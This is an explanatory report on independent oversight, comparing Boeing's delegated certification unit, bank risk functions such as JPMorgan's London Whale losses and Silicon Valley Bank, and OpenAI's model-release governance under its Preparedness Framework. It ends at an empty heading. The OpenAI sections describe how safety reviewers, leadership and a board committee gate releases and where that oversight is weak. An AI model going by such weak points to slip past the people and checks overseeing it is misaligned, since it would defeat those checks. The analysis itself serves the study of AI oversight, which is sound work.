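### The 2016 survey of pressure

In November 2016, near the end of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed members of its in-house certification unit about "undue pressure". More than 520 took part, roughly a third of the unit if it was already close to its later size. They worked on several airliners, as Bloomberg notes, so the results cover more than the MAX programme. A whistleblower gave the survey to Congress.

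The slides that the committee published give these results:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Perceived potential undue pressure | 39% of respondents |
| Met it in more than one situation | 80% of those who perceived it |
| Worried about consequences if they reported it | 29% of respondents |

About 200 people felt pressure, most of them more than once. Early press coverage, including Business Insider's, reported that 29% felt pressure, but in the slides that figure refers to fear of reporting pressure.

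Respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and their dual role. According to Business Insider, some members approved systems they had designed themselves. Even the lowest independence level in the functional safety standards would rule this out. Schedule pressure also showed in the countdown clock that the MAX programme's leaders kept in their conference room, and in the restricted stock options that Boeing gave the chief project engineer to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

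Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. More than 80% were confident that Boeing had procedures to deal with it, according to The Wall Street Journal. Neither figure contradicts the finding about fear, since people can know how to report a manager and still expect to suffer for it. However, people who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond to the survey, and the question covered "potential" pressure, which could mean anything from a blunt request to hurry up to a threat. The survey also doesn't show whether anyone approved something they should have rejected.

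### Missing access or missing independence?

The main failure at the FAA was that its engineers lacked access to information. They could not weigh a simulator result they had never seen, or ask for more testing of a change they did not know about. There were also too few of them to look for such information themselves.

The unit's members had much better access, and some of them asked the right questions. But they reported to Boeing rather than the FAA, so they lacked independence. The 2013 decision is the clearest example, because someone acting for the FAA accepted a description meant to reduce the FAA's scrutiny. It is harder to say how much pay and job security mattered. The member who asked about repeated activation spoke up inside Boeing, and may have stayed silent outside it because the job seemed to be only to check written requirements. The committee describes the members' view of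 compliance as too narrow.

The FAA depended on Boeing's employees to tell it which features were new and dangerous, so it could not know which certification tasks to keep for itself.

Some warnings failed even though they reached the right people. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the MAX factory who did not belong to the ODA unit, urged the head of the 737 programme to stop the production line because exhausted staff were making mistakes. Boeing kept increasing production. After the Lion Air crash Pierson wrote to the chief executive and then to every member of the board, but the board never replied. His knowledge of the problems and his access to the board did not help because he had no authority to stop the line himself. The committee found no evidence that production faults caused either crash.

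### The 2020 law and the 2024 panel

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. FAA rules already required companies to protect members of their certification units from interference, but the Act made it unlawful for supervisors at makers of large airliners to interfere with a member's certification work, and exposed those supervisors to civil penalties. Interference includes harassment, threats and assigning duties that conflict with the work. The Act also gave the FAA a say in who joins a unit, provided for FAA advisers to unit members, and barred companies from stopping members from talking to the agency.

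In 2021, Boeing moved the administration of its certification unit away from the design engineers and business divisions. The FAA raised new concerns about the unit's independence in August of that year, and Boeing replied that it was continually working to improve the processes that protect that independence. Boeing appointed an ombudsperson for the unit's members in 2022.

The Act also required an expert panel to review the results. From March 2023 to February 2024, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* found that the restructuring had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide whom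 Boeing furloughs first. Employees, including unit members, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them. In some cases, the managers who set an employee's pay could also investigate safety reports.

These findings deserve considerable weight because the panel interviewed so many people, but they do not show how common retaliation was. The panel published no figure comparable to the 39% from 2016. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some interviewees beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

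The panel also found that product safety accounted for only about 4% of the 2022 annual bonus award for Boeing's executives, so the people above the unit still had much stronger financial reasons to prioritize other things. In *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

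### Boeing's authority since 2025

After the crashes, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. In 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. Boeing kept its wider ODA, which the FAA renewed for three years from June 2025.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.14 million, a penalty mentioned in Particle.news' *FAA Partially Restores Boeing's Certification Role for 737 MAX and 787*. Among other violations, the agency alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX that the member had judged non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The alleged violations occurred between September 2023 and February 2024, well after Congress had outlawed such pressure from supervisors.

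The same month, the FAA let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again in alternate weeks. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing's staff and the government's inspectors reached similar findings. On 20 July 2026, Boeing regained the authority to certify all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) expects the change to free its inspectors to look for problems earlier in production, which is the usual argument for delegation.

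Alternating weeks was a sensible test because both sets of inspectors checked the same production lines. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing results, and the agency gave no figures in its announcement. The test also covered only the last step of production. Airways points out that the decision concerns certificates for individual aircraft, not the approval of their designs. An inspector could correctly certify that a 737 MAX matched its approved design while that design still contained the original MCAS.

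When the FAA restored part of Boeing's authority in 2025, it said its inspectors would also check whether employees could report safety problems without fear of retribution. No repeat of the 2016 survey seems to have been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether unit members feel less pressure than they did before the crashes.

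## Bank risk functions: rules, failures and measured effects

A bank's risk function estimates how much the bank could lose on its loans and trades, sets limits on those losses and objects when a business unit exceeds them. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have given its head, the chief risk officer, several protections that members of Boeing's certification unit lacked, including direct access to the board and a board vote on the officer's pay and dismissal. Economists can also compare strong and weak risk functions across hundreds of listed banks, while too few companies build large airliners to allow a similar comparison.

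### What the rules give a chief risk officer

The international standard is the *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026), issued by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of central banks and bank supervisors. Under these guidelines, the chief risk officer of a large bank should report directly to the board or its risk committee and be able to meet them without executive directors present. The board or committee should approve the officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget. A board can still remove an officer who objects too often, but the bank should disclose any removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

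The chief risk officer must have all necessary information, and the risk function needs access to every business line that could create a material risk. The officer should not run a business that earns revenue, or also serve as the finance chief, operations chief or head of audit. Some banks rotate staff between business and risk jobs to help each side understand the other, but risk managers should not oversee activities they used to run. AI developers face the same trade-off when a researcher who helped train a model joins the team that tests it.

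The guidelines are not law, and each country decides how to apply them. Their core requirement, an officer with "sufficient stature, independence, resources and access to the board", already appears in Better Regulation's *Principle 6* (2015).

The United States has two main sets of rules. A Federal Reserve regulation covers bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the board of a holding company with at least $100 billion in assets must have an independent committee that deals only with risk and reviews reports from the chief risk officer at least quarterly. The rules for smaller companies have similar wording about the officer. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, sets the rules for banks themselves, known as its "heightened standards".

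| | Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | Code of Federal Regulations | OCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Board or its risk committee | Both the risk committee and the chief executive | One level below the chief executive, with unrestricted access to the board |
| Appointment and removal | Board or committee approves; bank discloses a removal | No specific protection | Board or committee approves |
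| Pay | Board or committee approves | Must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk | Board or committee approves every year |
| Disagreements | Officer can meet the board without executives | Officer reports deficiencies and new risks to the committee | Risk function must tell the board when it differs significantly from the chief executive |

The OCC's rule on disagreements goes furthest. The risk function must also tell the board if the chief executive ignores the bank's risk rules or lets the business units ignore them. Boeing's unit members had no such duty when the simulator test went badly. A duty to report makes it easier to speak up, because an officer can tell an angry chief executive that the rules required the report.

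Under the EU's banking directive, a bank cannot remove its head of risk without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role. The European Banking Authority's 2021 guidelines add that the head of risk should be able to challenge decisions by managers and by the board, and that the bank should record the grounds for any objection.

None of these rules gives the officer a general power to stop a loan or a trade. The European guidelines let each bank decide whether to grant the officer a veto over decisions below board level. A bank that grants one must define what the veto covers and how managers can appeal.

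Some chief risk officers sit on the committee that approves large loans. They learn a lot there, but the Basel Committee points out that if a loan later looks dangerous, they have to criticise a decision they took part in. Some banks therefore let the officer veto a loan but not vote for it. A safety team that signs off a model's release would face the same conflict if reports of misuse came in later.

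### A higher threshold for the strictest standards

The OCC's heightened standards apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In December 2025 the agency proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion. It argues in its Federal Register notice (2025) that the standards are so prescriptive and burdensome that they may be justified only for the largest and most complex banks. Other banks could then design risk frameworks to suit their own business, and their employees could spend more time carrying out the bank's strategy.

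The change would reduce the number of lenders under the standards from 38 to eight, according to Jarvis (2025) in *OCC Wants 'Heightened Standards' Only For Biggest Banks*. Mondaq's *OCC proposes higher threshold for applying heightened standards* reports a reduction from 31 organisations to five. The counts probably differ because one parent company can own several banks.

The OCC seems not to have adopted the proposal yet. The $50 billion threshold was still in the federal code in late August 2026, and the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to 2 December, includes no final version. If the OCC adopts the proposal, a bank with $600 billion in assets would normally no longer have to tell its board about disagreements between its risk function and its chief executive. The OCC could still apply the standards to a bank below the new threshold that it considers highly complex or unusually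 risky, but it expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances. The Federal Reserve's separate rule for parent companies would not change.

There is a reasonable argument for the proposal, since detailed rules can lead a risk function to focus on producing paperwork. But the provisions on board access, dismissal and escalation are short and cost little to follow, so the OCC could have kept them for mid-sized banks and dropped the rest.

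### Effective challenge

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much a portfolio could lose. Most of these models are far simpler than large language models, but a bank that relies on a faulty one may not notice until it has lost money. Banks therefore assign people who did not build a model to examine it. These reviewers are the closest banking counterpart to the independent evaluators of an AI model.

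In its 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve called this examination "effective challenge", which it defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them corrected. It depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on approving the model has the wrong incentives, and one who can't follow the mathematics lacks competence. Developers can ignore even a good report if the reviewer has no influence. The guidance also said control staff should have authority to restrict a model's use, which is a limited form of stop authority.

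Suppose a model predicts that 2% of a bank's 10,000 small-business loans, or 200, will default within a year. The reviewers examine the model's data and assumptions, and might find that the developers used only records from years of economic growth. They also compare predictions with results. If the loans defaulted independently, the standard deviation of the number of defaults would be the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 14. A result of 300 defaults would then be about seven standard deviations above the prediction, too far to be explained by chance. Either the 2% is wrong or the defaults are connected, perhaps because a recession hit many borrowers at once. The reviewers can then insist that the developers correct the model, or that the bank stop using it for large loans in the meantime.

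In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still defines effective challenge by expertise, independence, and enough standing to bring about change. The new guidance is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also withdrew the OCC's handbook booklet on the subject.

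The new text puts less weight on the structure of the risk function, on the grounds that the quality of a review depends instead on its rigour and effectiveness. This is partly true, but structure affects rigour. A reviewer will probably examine a model less closely if their manager has promised it to the trading desk by a certain date.

Reviewers should generally finish reviewing a model before a bank first uses it, but an urgent business need can justify earlier use. The bank should then consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Anthropic did something similar with early versions of Mythos Preview. The exception is sensible, though nearly every AI developer in a close race could call its need urgent.

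The revised guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The OCC (2026) partly filled this gap in November with a framework for examining banks' use of "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for all AI. The framework suggests more independent validation where an AI system could do more harm. It judges risk by the consequences of failure and how freely the system can act, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple program that can send payments may therefore need closer checking than an advanced model that only drafts memos. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. It covers banks that use AI, not the companies that develop it.

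Effective challenge works best when reviewers can compare predictions with many actual results. Loans default every month, so reviewers soon learn whether a credit model is wrong. An AI developer's evaluators have no comparable record of catastrophes, so they have to rely more on assumptions and on tests that may not resemble real use.

### JPMorgan and the London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio that its own measurements had repeatedly shown to be too risky. The Chief Investment Office, which ran the portfolio, invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. Rivals nicknamed one of them the "London Whale" because the positions were so large. The portfolio grew from about $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion by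 the end of the year and $157 billion by the end of March 2012.

Much of what follows comes from two detailed reports published in 2013, one by a task force that JPMorgan appointed and the other by a US Senate subcommittee.

The bank set a $95 million limit on the office's value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the office exceeded that limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million. Senior executives temporarily raised the bank's limit. At the end of the month, the office switched to a new VaR model, which ended the breach although the traders had not reduced their positions. For 27 January, the old model gave a VaR of $132 million and the new one gave $66 million.

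Part of the new model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. One formula, meant to measure how much a rate had moved, divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. For a move from 100 to 110, it gave 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%, when the correct answer was 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%. The error halved every measured movement, which made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. It is unclear how much of the fall in VaR came from this error and how much from the model's other assumptions.

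JPMorgan had an independent group to review such models. The group noticed that the manual spreadsheets were prone to error but approved the model anyway. According to the task force, the investment office had pressed for a quick decision, which may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook the flaws. The reviewers had some independence from the traders and enough access to see at least one of the main weaknesses, but they lacked the time or the influence to make the office fix the spreadsheets first.

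Other measurements showed the danger more clearly. Early in 2012, one of the bank's risk measures indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to its actual loss. A senior risk manager in the investment office dismissed the figure as "garbage". From January to April, the office exceeded its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times. Managers often responded by raising the limit or questioning the measurement.

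The risk managers in JPMorgan's investment office worked closely with the traders and partly answered to the head of the office. The office had no chief risk officer of its own until early 2012, when it appointed a man with little experience in risk management. Its risk committee met only three times in 2011, usually without anyone from other parts of the bank who might have questioned the strategy. The company as a whole had a chief risk officer, and its board had a risk committee, but neither made the traders cut the portfolio in time.

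The head of the investment office gave the order to stop, telling the traders on 23 March to put their phones down. By then the bank could not sell its positions quickly without making prices worse, and most of the losses were still to come. A right to halt trading would have been much more useful in January. Similarly, a right to withdraw an AI model is much more useful before the model has spread through a company's internal systems, because withdrawing it later may be disruptive and may not undo what it has done.

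The OCC was at a disadvantage too, because JPMorgan had left information about the portfolio out of its regular reports. JPMorgan later paid about $920 million to settle with several regulators. People inside the bank, by contrast, had hundreds of recorded breaches and an accurate forecast, but the risk managers closest to the trades were too weak to make anyone act on them.

### Silicon Valley Bank without a chief risk officer

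Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, after going without a chief risk officer for about eight months of the previous year. The bank served technology companies, and its parent's assets had roughly tripled in two years, to about $211 billion at the end of 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds. Existing bonds lose value when interest rates rise, and a portfolio with a duration of six years loses about 6% if rates rise by one percentage point. By the end of 2022, losses on the bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity came to about $15 billion, almost as much as the parent's total equity.

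According to the Federal Reserve's review of April 2023, the bank had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. In April 2022 it changed its assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank. The new assumptions reduced the measured risk and helped bring it back within the limits, much as JPMorgan's new VaR model had done. The bank also removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates.

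That same month the chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, stopped performing the role. She left the company in October, and her successor started around the end of December. The company explained the gap in a document for shareholders in March 2023, a week before the bank failed. The Basel guidelines call for a bank to disclose the removal of a chief risk officer, but outsiders have little chance to ask about a change announced almost a year later.

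The bank bought most of the bonds while it still had a chief risk officer, and the breaches began years before she left, so the vacancy alone does not explain the failure. It probably did matter in 2022, when rates were rising and a strong officer could have argued for keeping the hedges or raising capital early. The executives might not have listened, since their pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns and took no account of risk measures.

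The board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven in 2021. But according to the Federal Reserve, management did not give the full board adequate information about the bank's risks.

In 2022 the Federal Reserve's examiners also told the bank that its board oversight, risk management and internal audit were deficient. They gave it time to improve and were slow to compel changes, and it had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed.

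American regulators have since moved away from findings of that kind. In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted rules that direct examiners towards material financial risks and limit how far back they may look, according to Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes this as a shift away from concerns about process and documentation. The Federal Reserve supervised Silicon Valley Bank, so these rules would not have applied to the bank's examiners. Supporters could also argue that the bank's real problem was financial and that a long list of procedural complaints distracted from it. But a weak or vacant risk office usually looks like a process problem until the bank loses money.

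### Do banks with strong risk functions take less risk?

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli published the best-known study of this question in 2013. They scored the strength of the risk function at just over 70 large listed American bank holding companies, using data from 1995 to 2010. The score combined six facts, four of them about the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with banking or financial experience, and whether it met more often than average.

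The chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's is a useful measure because it reflects the risk officer's standing, which a job title doesn't. If the chief executive earns $10 million and the chief risk officer earns $1 million, other executives can guess that the chief executive's opinion will carry more weight in a disagreement.

The main outcome was tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average loss on a company's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days). This average reflects how large the losses were on those days, whereas VaR is only the loss at which the worst 5% begins. Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it, and their shares performed better. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and higher profits in the next.

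Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) compared American banks' share returns and return on equity during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better on both measures than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. General features of good governance, such as a high share of independent directors, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results. The finding on reporting lines supports the rule that the officer should report to the board, but share returns are an indirect measure of risk, and a bank can do well in one crisis because it happened to avoid mortgages.

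Other research raises doubts about parts of Ellul and Yerramilli's score. Bernadette Minton and colleagues reported in 2014 that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors did worse during the crisis, and suggested that these directors had supported greater risk-taking beforehand. Adding knowledgeable people therefore does not guarantee caution. Both findings can still be right, since expertise on a risk committee may have different effects from expertise on the whole board.

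### The selection problem

A bank with a cautious chief executive may hire a powerful risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans. Economists would then find that strong risk functions are correlated with low risk, even if the officer did nothing to reduce it.

In a hypothetical sample of 100 banks, 50 are cautious and 50 are bold. On bad days, shares in the cautious banks fall by 4% and shares in the bold ones by 6%, whatever their risk officers do. Forty of the cautious banks have strong risk functions, but only ten of the bold ones do. The average fall among banks with strong functions is (40 × 4% + 10 × 6%) ÷ 50, or 4.4%. Among banks with weak functions it is (10 × 4% + 40 × 6%) ÷ 50, or 5.6%. Strong functions therefore appear to reduce the fall by 1.2 percentage points, although they have no effect.

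Some evidence suggests that banks have lasting differences of this kind. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and colleagues found in 2012 that banks whose shares did badly in the 1998 financial crisis also tended to do badly in the one that began in 2007. Banks that had kept the same chief executive did not account for this pattern, so a bank's business model or culture seems to persist even when its leaders change.

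Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed the problem by comparing each company with itself over time. If a company's caution never changes, it cannot explain why tail risk falls after the risk function becomes stronger. The method doesn't help if caution does change, for example when a new chief executive arrives, promotes the risk officer and sells the riskiest assets in the same year. Selection can also hide a real benefit, because a bank that moves into complicated trading may hire a strong risk officer when it is about to take more risk.

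The Dodd-Frank Act, the American law that followed the financial crisis, created the nearest thing to an experiment that assigns risk officers to banks at random. It led to rules requiring banks above certain sizes to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer as well. Bank Director's *Do risk committees and chief risk officers make banks safer* described the requirements when they were still proposals. Some banks already complied, while others changed because the law required it, not because they had become more cautious.

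Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and colleagues used this difference in a paper first released by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. They calculated how much risk changed at the banks that had to adopt a committee or an officer, then subtracted the change at other banks over the same period to remove the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a stronger economy. They also compared banks just above the size thresholds with banks just below them. They detected no effect on risk from either the committee or the officer.

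This result is better evidence than the earlier correlations of what happens when a law forces a bank to create the post, but it is weaker evidence that risk officers are useless. Few American banks have assets close to $50 billion, so the comparison there could miss a moderate effect. The years after the crisis were also fairly calm, which left few disasters for a risk function to prevent. Most importantly, a bank can obey the law by appointing someone whom nobody listens to. Ellul and Yerramilli's score includes pay and rank, while the legal requirement mainly produced the post itself. The two findings are consistent if standing matters and a title alone does not, although nobody has yet tested that by assigning standing at random.

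In 2021, René Stulz and colleagues also found that setting up a board risk committee did not lower a bank's risk on average, but they explained the result differently. They argued that no reduction should be expected, because a committee that understands the bank's risks can help it take the amount of risk that suits its shareholders, and for some banks that means taking more. On this view, a risk function should not be judged by whether the bank's risk falls.

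A chief risk officer normally enforces a limit the board has approved. If the board accepts too much risk to depositors or taxpayers, even an independent and well-informed officer will enforce a limit that is too loose. Safety teams at AI developers face the same problem when they apply thresholds their own company set, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company.

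## OpenAI: who reviews a model and who decides on release

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff assesses how dangerous a new model is and recommends whether to release it. The chief executive decides, and a board committee can delay the release. Bank regulators want a chief risk officer to have direct access to the board and some protection from dismissal, but OpenAI's published policy provides neither for its staff reviewers.

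### From test results to a release decision

OpenAI's policy is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A trial version in December 2023 set up a Preparedness team to study catastrophic risks and a Safety Advisory Group to advise on them, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, still seems to be current, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

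The framework deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented danger. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well.

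Suppose a new model does well on OpenAI's automated biology tests. The testers use a version that rarely refuses requests, so refusals do not hide what the model can do. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or has not reached the High threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study.

If the model has reached High, staff write a second report on its safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring users and limiting who gets access. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or recommend stronger ones. It is supposed to keep its requests as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining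 risk.

Leadership can also decide without the group. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", so it cannot hold up a launch by failing to reach a conclusion. This protects the company from an indecisive committee, but it also allows a launch to go ahead while the reviewers are still unsure. The group therefore advises on releases but has no power to approve them. It does decide some other matters itself, such as whether to approve OpenAI's accounts of how each kind of ability could lead to severe harm, and whether the framework covers a particular model when that is unclear.

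| Body | Members | Who appoints them | Role in a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Senior safety staff from several departments | Leadership, for one year at a time | Assesses the danger and the safeguards, then makes a recommendation |
| Leadership | Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates | The board | Decides on release and provides resources for safeguards |
| Safety and Security Committee | Four directors | The board | Reviews decisions; can delay or halt a release |

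Leadership also appoints the group's chair, who settles any disagreement among its members. A member who objects too often can therefore lose the seat within a year without being dismissed. The framework does not name the members. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the group (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). Without a full list, outsiders cannot tell whether any members helped build the models they assess, which even the lowest independence level for functional safety assessors would forbid.

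The group's access rights look better than its independence. It reviews the two reports and "all other relevant materials", and it can ask for more tests and get opinions from outside experts. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. This is useful because a tester can find out whether the group understood the test.

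The framework sets no minimum time for testing and does not require anyone to tell the board when leadership rejects the group's advice. The OCC imposes a similar reporting duty on the risk functions of large American banks. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's conclusions and reasons, so directors could learn of a disagreement by asking for it.

Leadership may also weaken OpenAI's safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but leadership would judge whether OpenAI had met them while also worrying about losing customers.

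Outsiders seldom learn what the group recommended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company judged its safeguards sufficient to release Astra, the first model it had rated Critical, but does not mention the group's advice.

### The committee that can delay a release

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The first directors on it were chief executive Sam Altman, chairman Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism* (2024). OpenAI also added five of its own technical and policy experts, including the heads of preparedness and safety systems. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and much of what it had to review was its own members' work.

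In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board, without Sam Altman. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee and the full board could delay a release until they were satisfied about its safety. The committee had already reviewed the safety tests of the o1 model, which OpenAI was releasing at the time.

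The committee's weak point is that company leadership briefs it on the safety tests for major releases, so the executives who want a launch also present the evidence on whether to allow it. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk committee met often, but management still failed to give the full board adequate information. OpenAI's committee has some protection because it can demand reports and has regular contact with safety and security staff. It is not publicly known whether those staff can speak to directors without an executive in the room.

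The committee gained outside backing in October 2025 through OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI needed them to accept its plan to restructure the business because it began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. The agreements place the committee under the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds permit it. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

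Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend all of the company's board meetings and see the information its directors receive about AI safety, the Associated Press reported (Fortune, 2025). The committee's other three members sat on both boards at the time, so only Kolter, the chair, was clearly separate from the business.

Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements confirmed powers the committee already had. That is mostly true of the power to delay a release, but that power previously came from a company announcement, which OpenAI could have reversed with another one. Now OpenAI would have to answer to two state governments if it withdrew the power. The right to act below the thresholds also matters, because without it the committee could only enforce limits that the company had set for itself.

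In the same interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release. In 2026 he testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders and the owner of its rival xAI. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial, Kolter said that the committee had formally delayed model releases. He was under oath, so the delays very probably happened. But they are evidence that the committee can overrule the chief executive only if he opposed them, and everyone may have already agreed to wait.

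### GPT-4 in India, 2022

Before the Safety Advisory Group existed, OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major releases. In 2022, Microsoft gave some Bing users in India access to an early version of GPT-4 before the board had reviewed it.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, described the episode at the Musk trial in May 2026, where Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness. She said that the model did not present a huge risk but that the company needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were still low, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The Piedmont Exedra, a local newspaper, reports that a former director who had voted to dismiss Altman testified the same day and also suggested that the company was failing in its mission.

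Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Even if she is right, the comparison does not address the point about India. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman and that Musk said he would appeal. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle how well the company reviewed its models.

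The basic facts about the test in India do not depend on Campbell's account. Microsoft first denied the story when *The New York Times* reported it in 2024, then confirmed that it had run a small test with an early version of the model and without prior review. Because Microsoft ran the test, the episode is better evidence of a gap between the two companies than of OpenAI overruling its own reviewers. The board had a right to review the model but no technical means of keeping it from users until the review was over.

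### Superalignment's computing power, 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two senior researchers, led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date, to be used over four years.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and the team ended after about ten months. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune (2024) reports that he also accused the company of neglecting safety culture in favour of "shiny products". That month, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

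How badly OpenAI broke its promise depends on how one reads it. If the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it promised 20 units over four years. An even schedule would provide five units a year, or about four in the ten months that the team lasted. If OpenAI had planned to provide most of the computing power in the last two years, it could have supplied one or two units by May 2024 and still claimed to be on schedule. The company's total was also growing quickly, so 20 units would have been a shrinking share of it. Kahn reported that OpenAI never clarified which reading it intended.

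Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then published a longer response. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*, they said they were aware of the risks of advanced AI and had helped pioneer testing for catastrophic threats. Neither reply said how much computing power the team had received.

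Outsiders cannot settle the matter without that figure. But the team's leader and several anonymous colleagues described the same shortage, and the company did not contradict them. Even on the interpretation most favorable to OpenAI, the team could not count on its budget. It had to ask executives for chips that they also wanted for products, and it could not appeal to anyone above them when they refused.

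### A week to test GPT-4o, 2024

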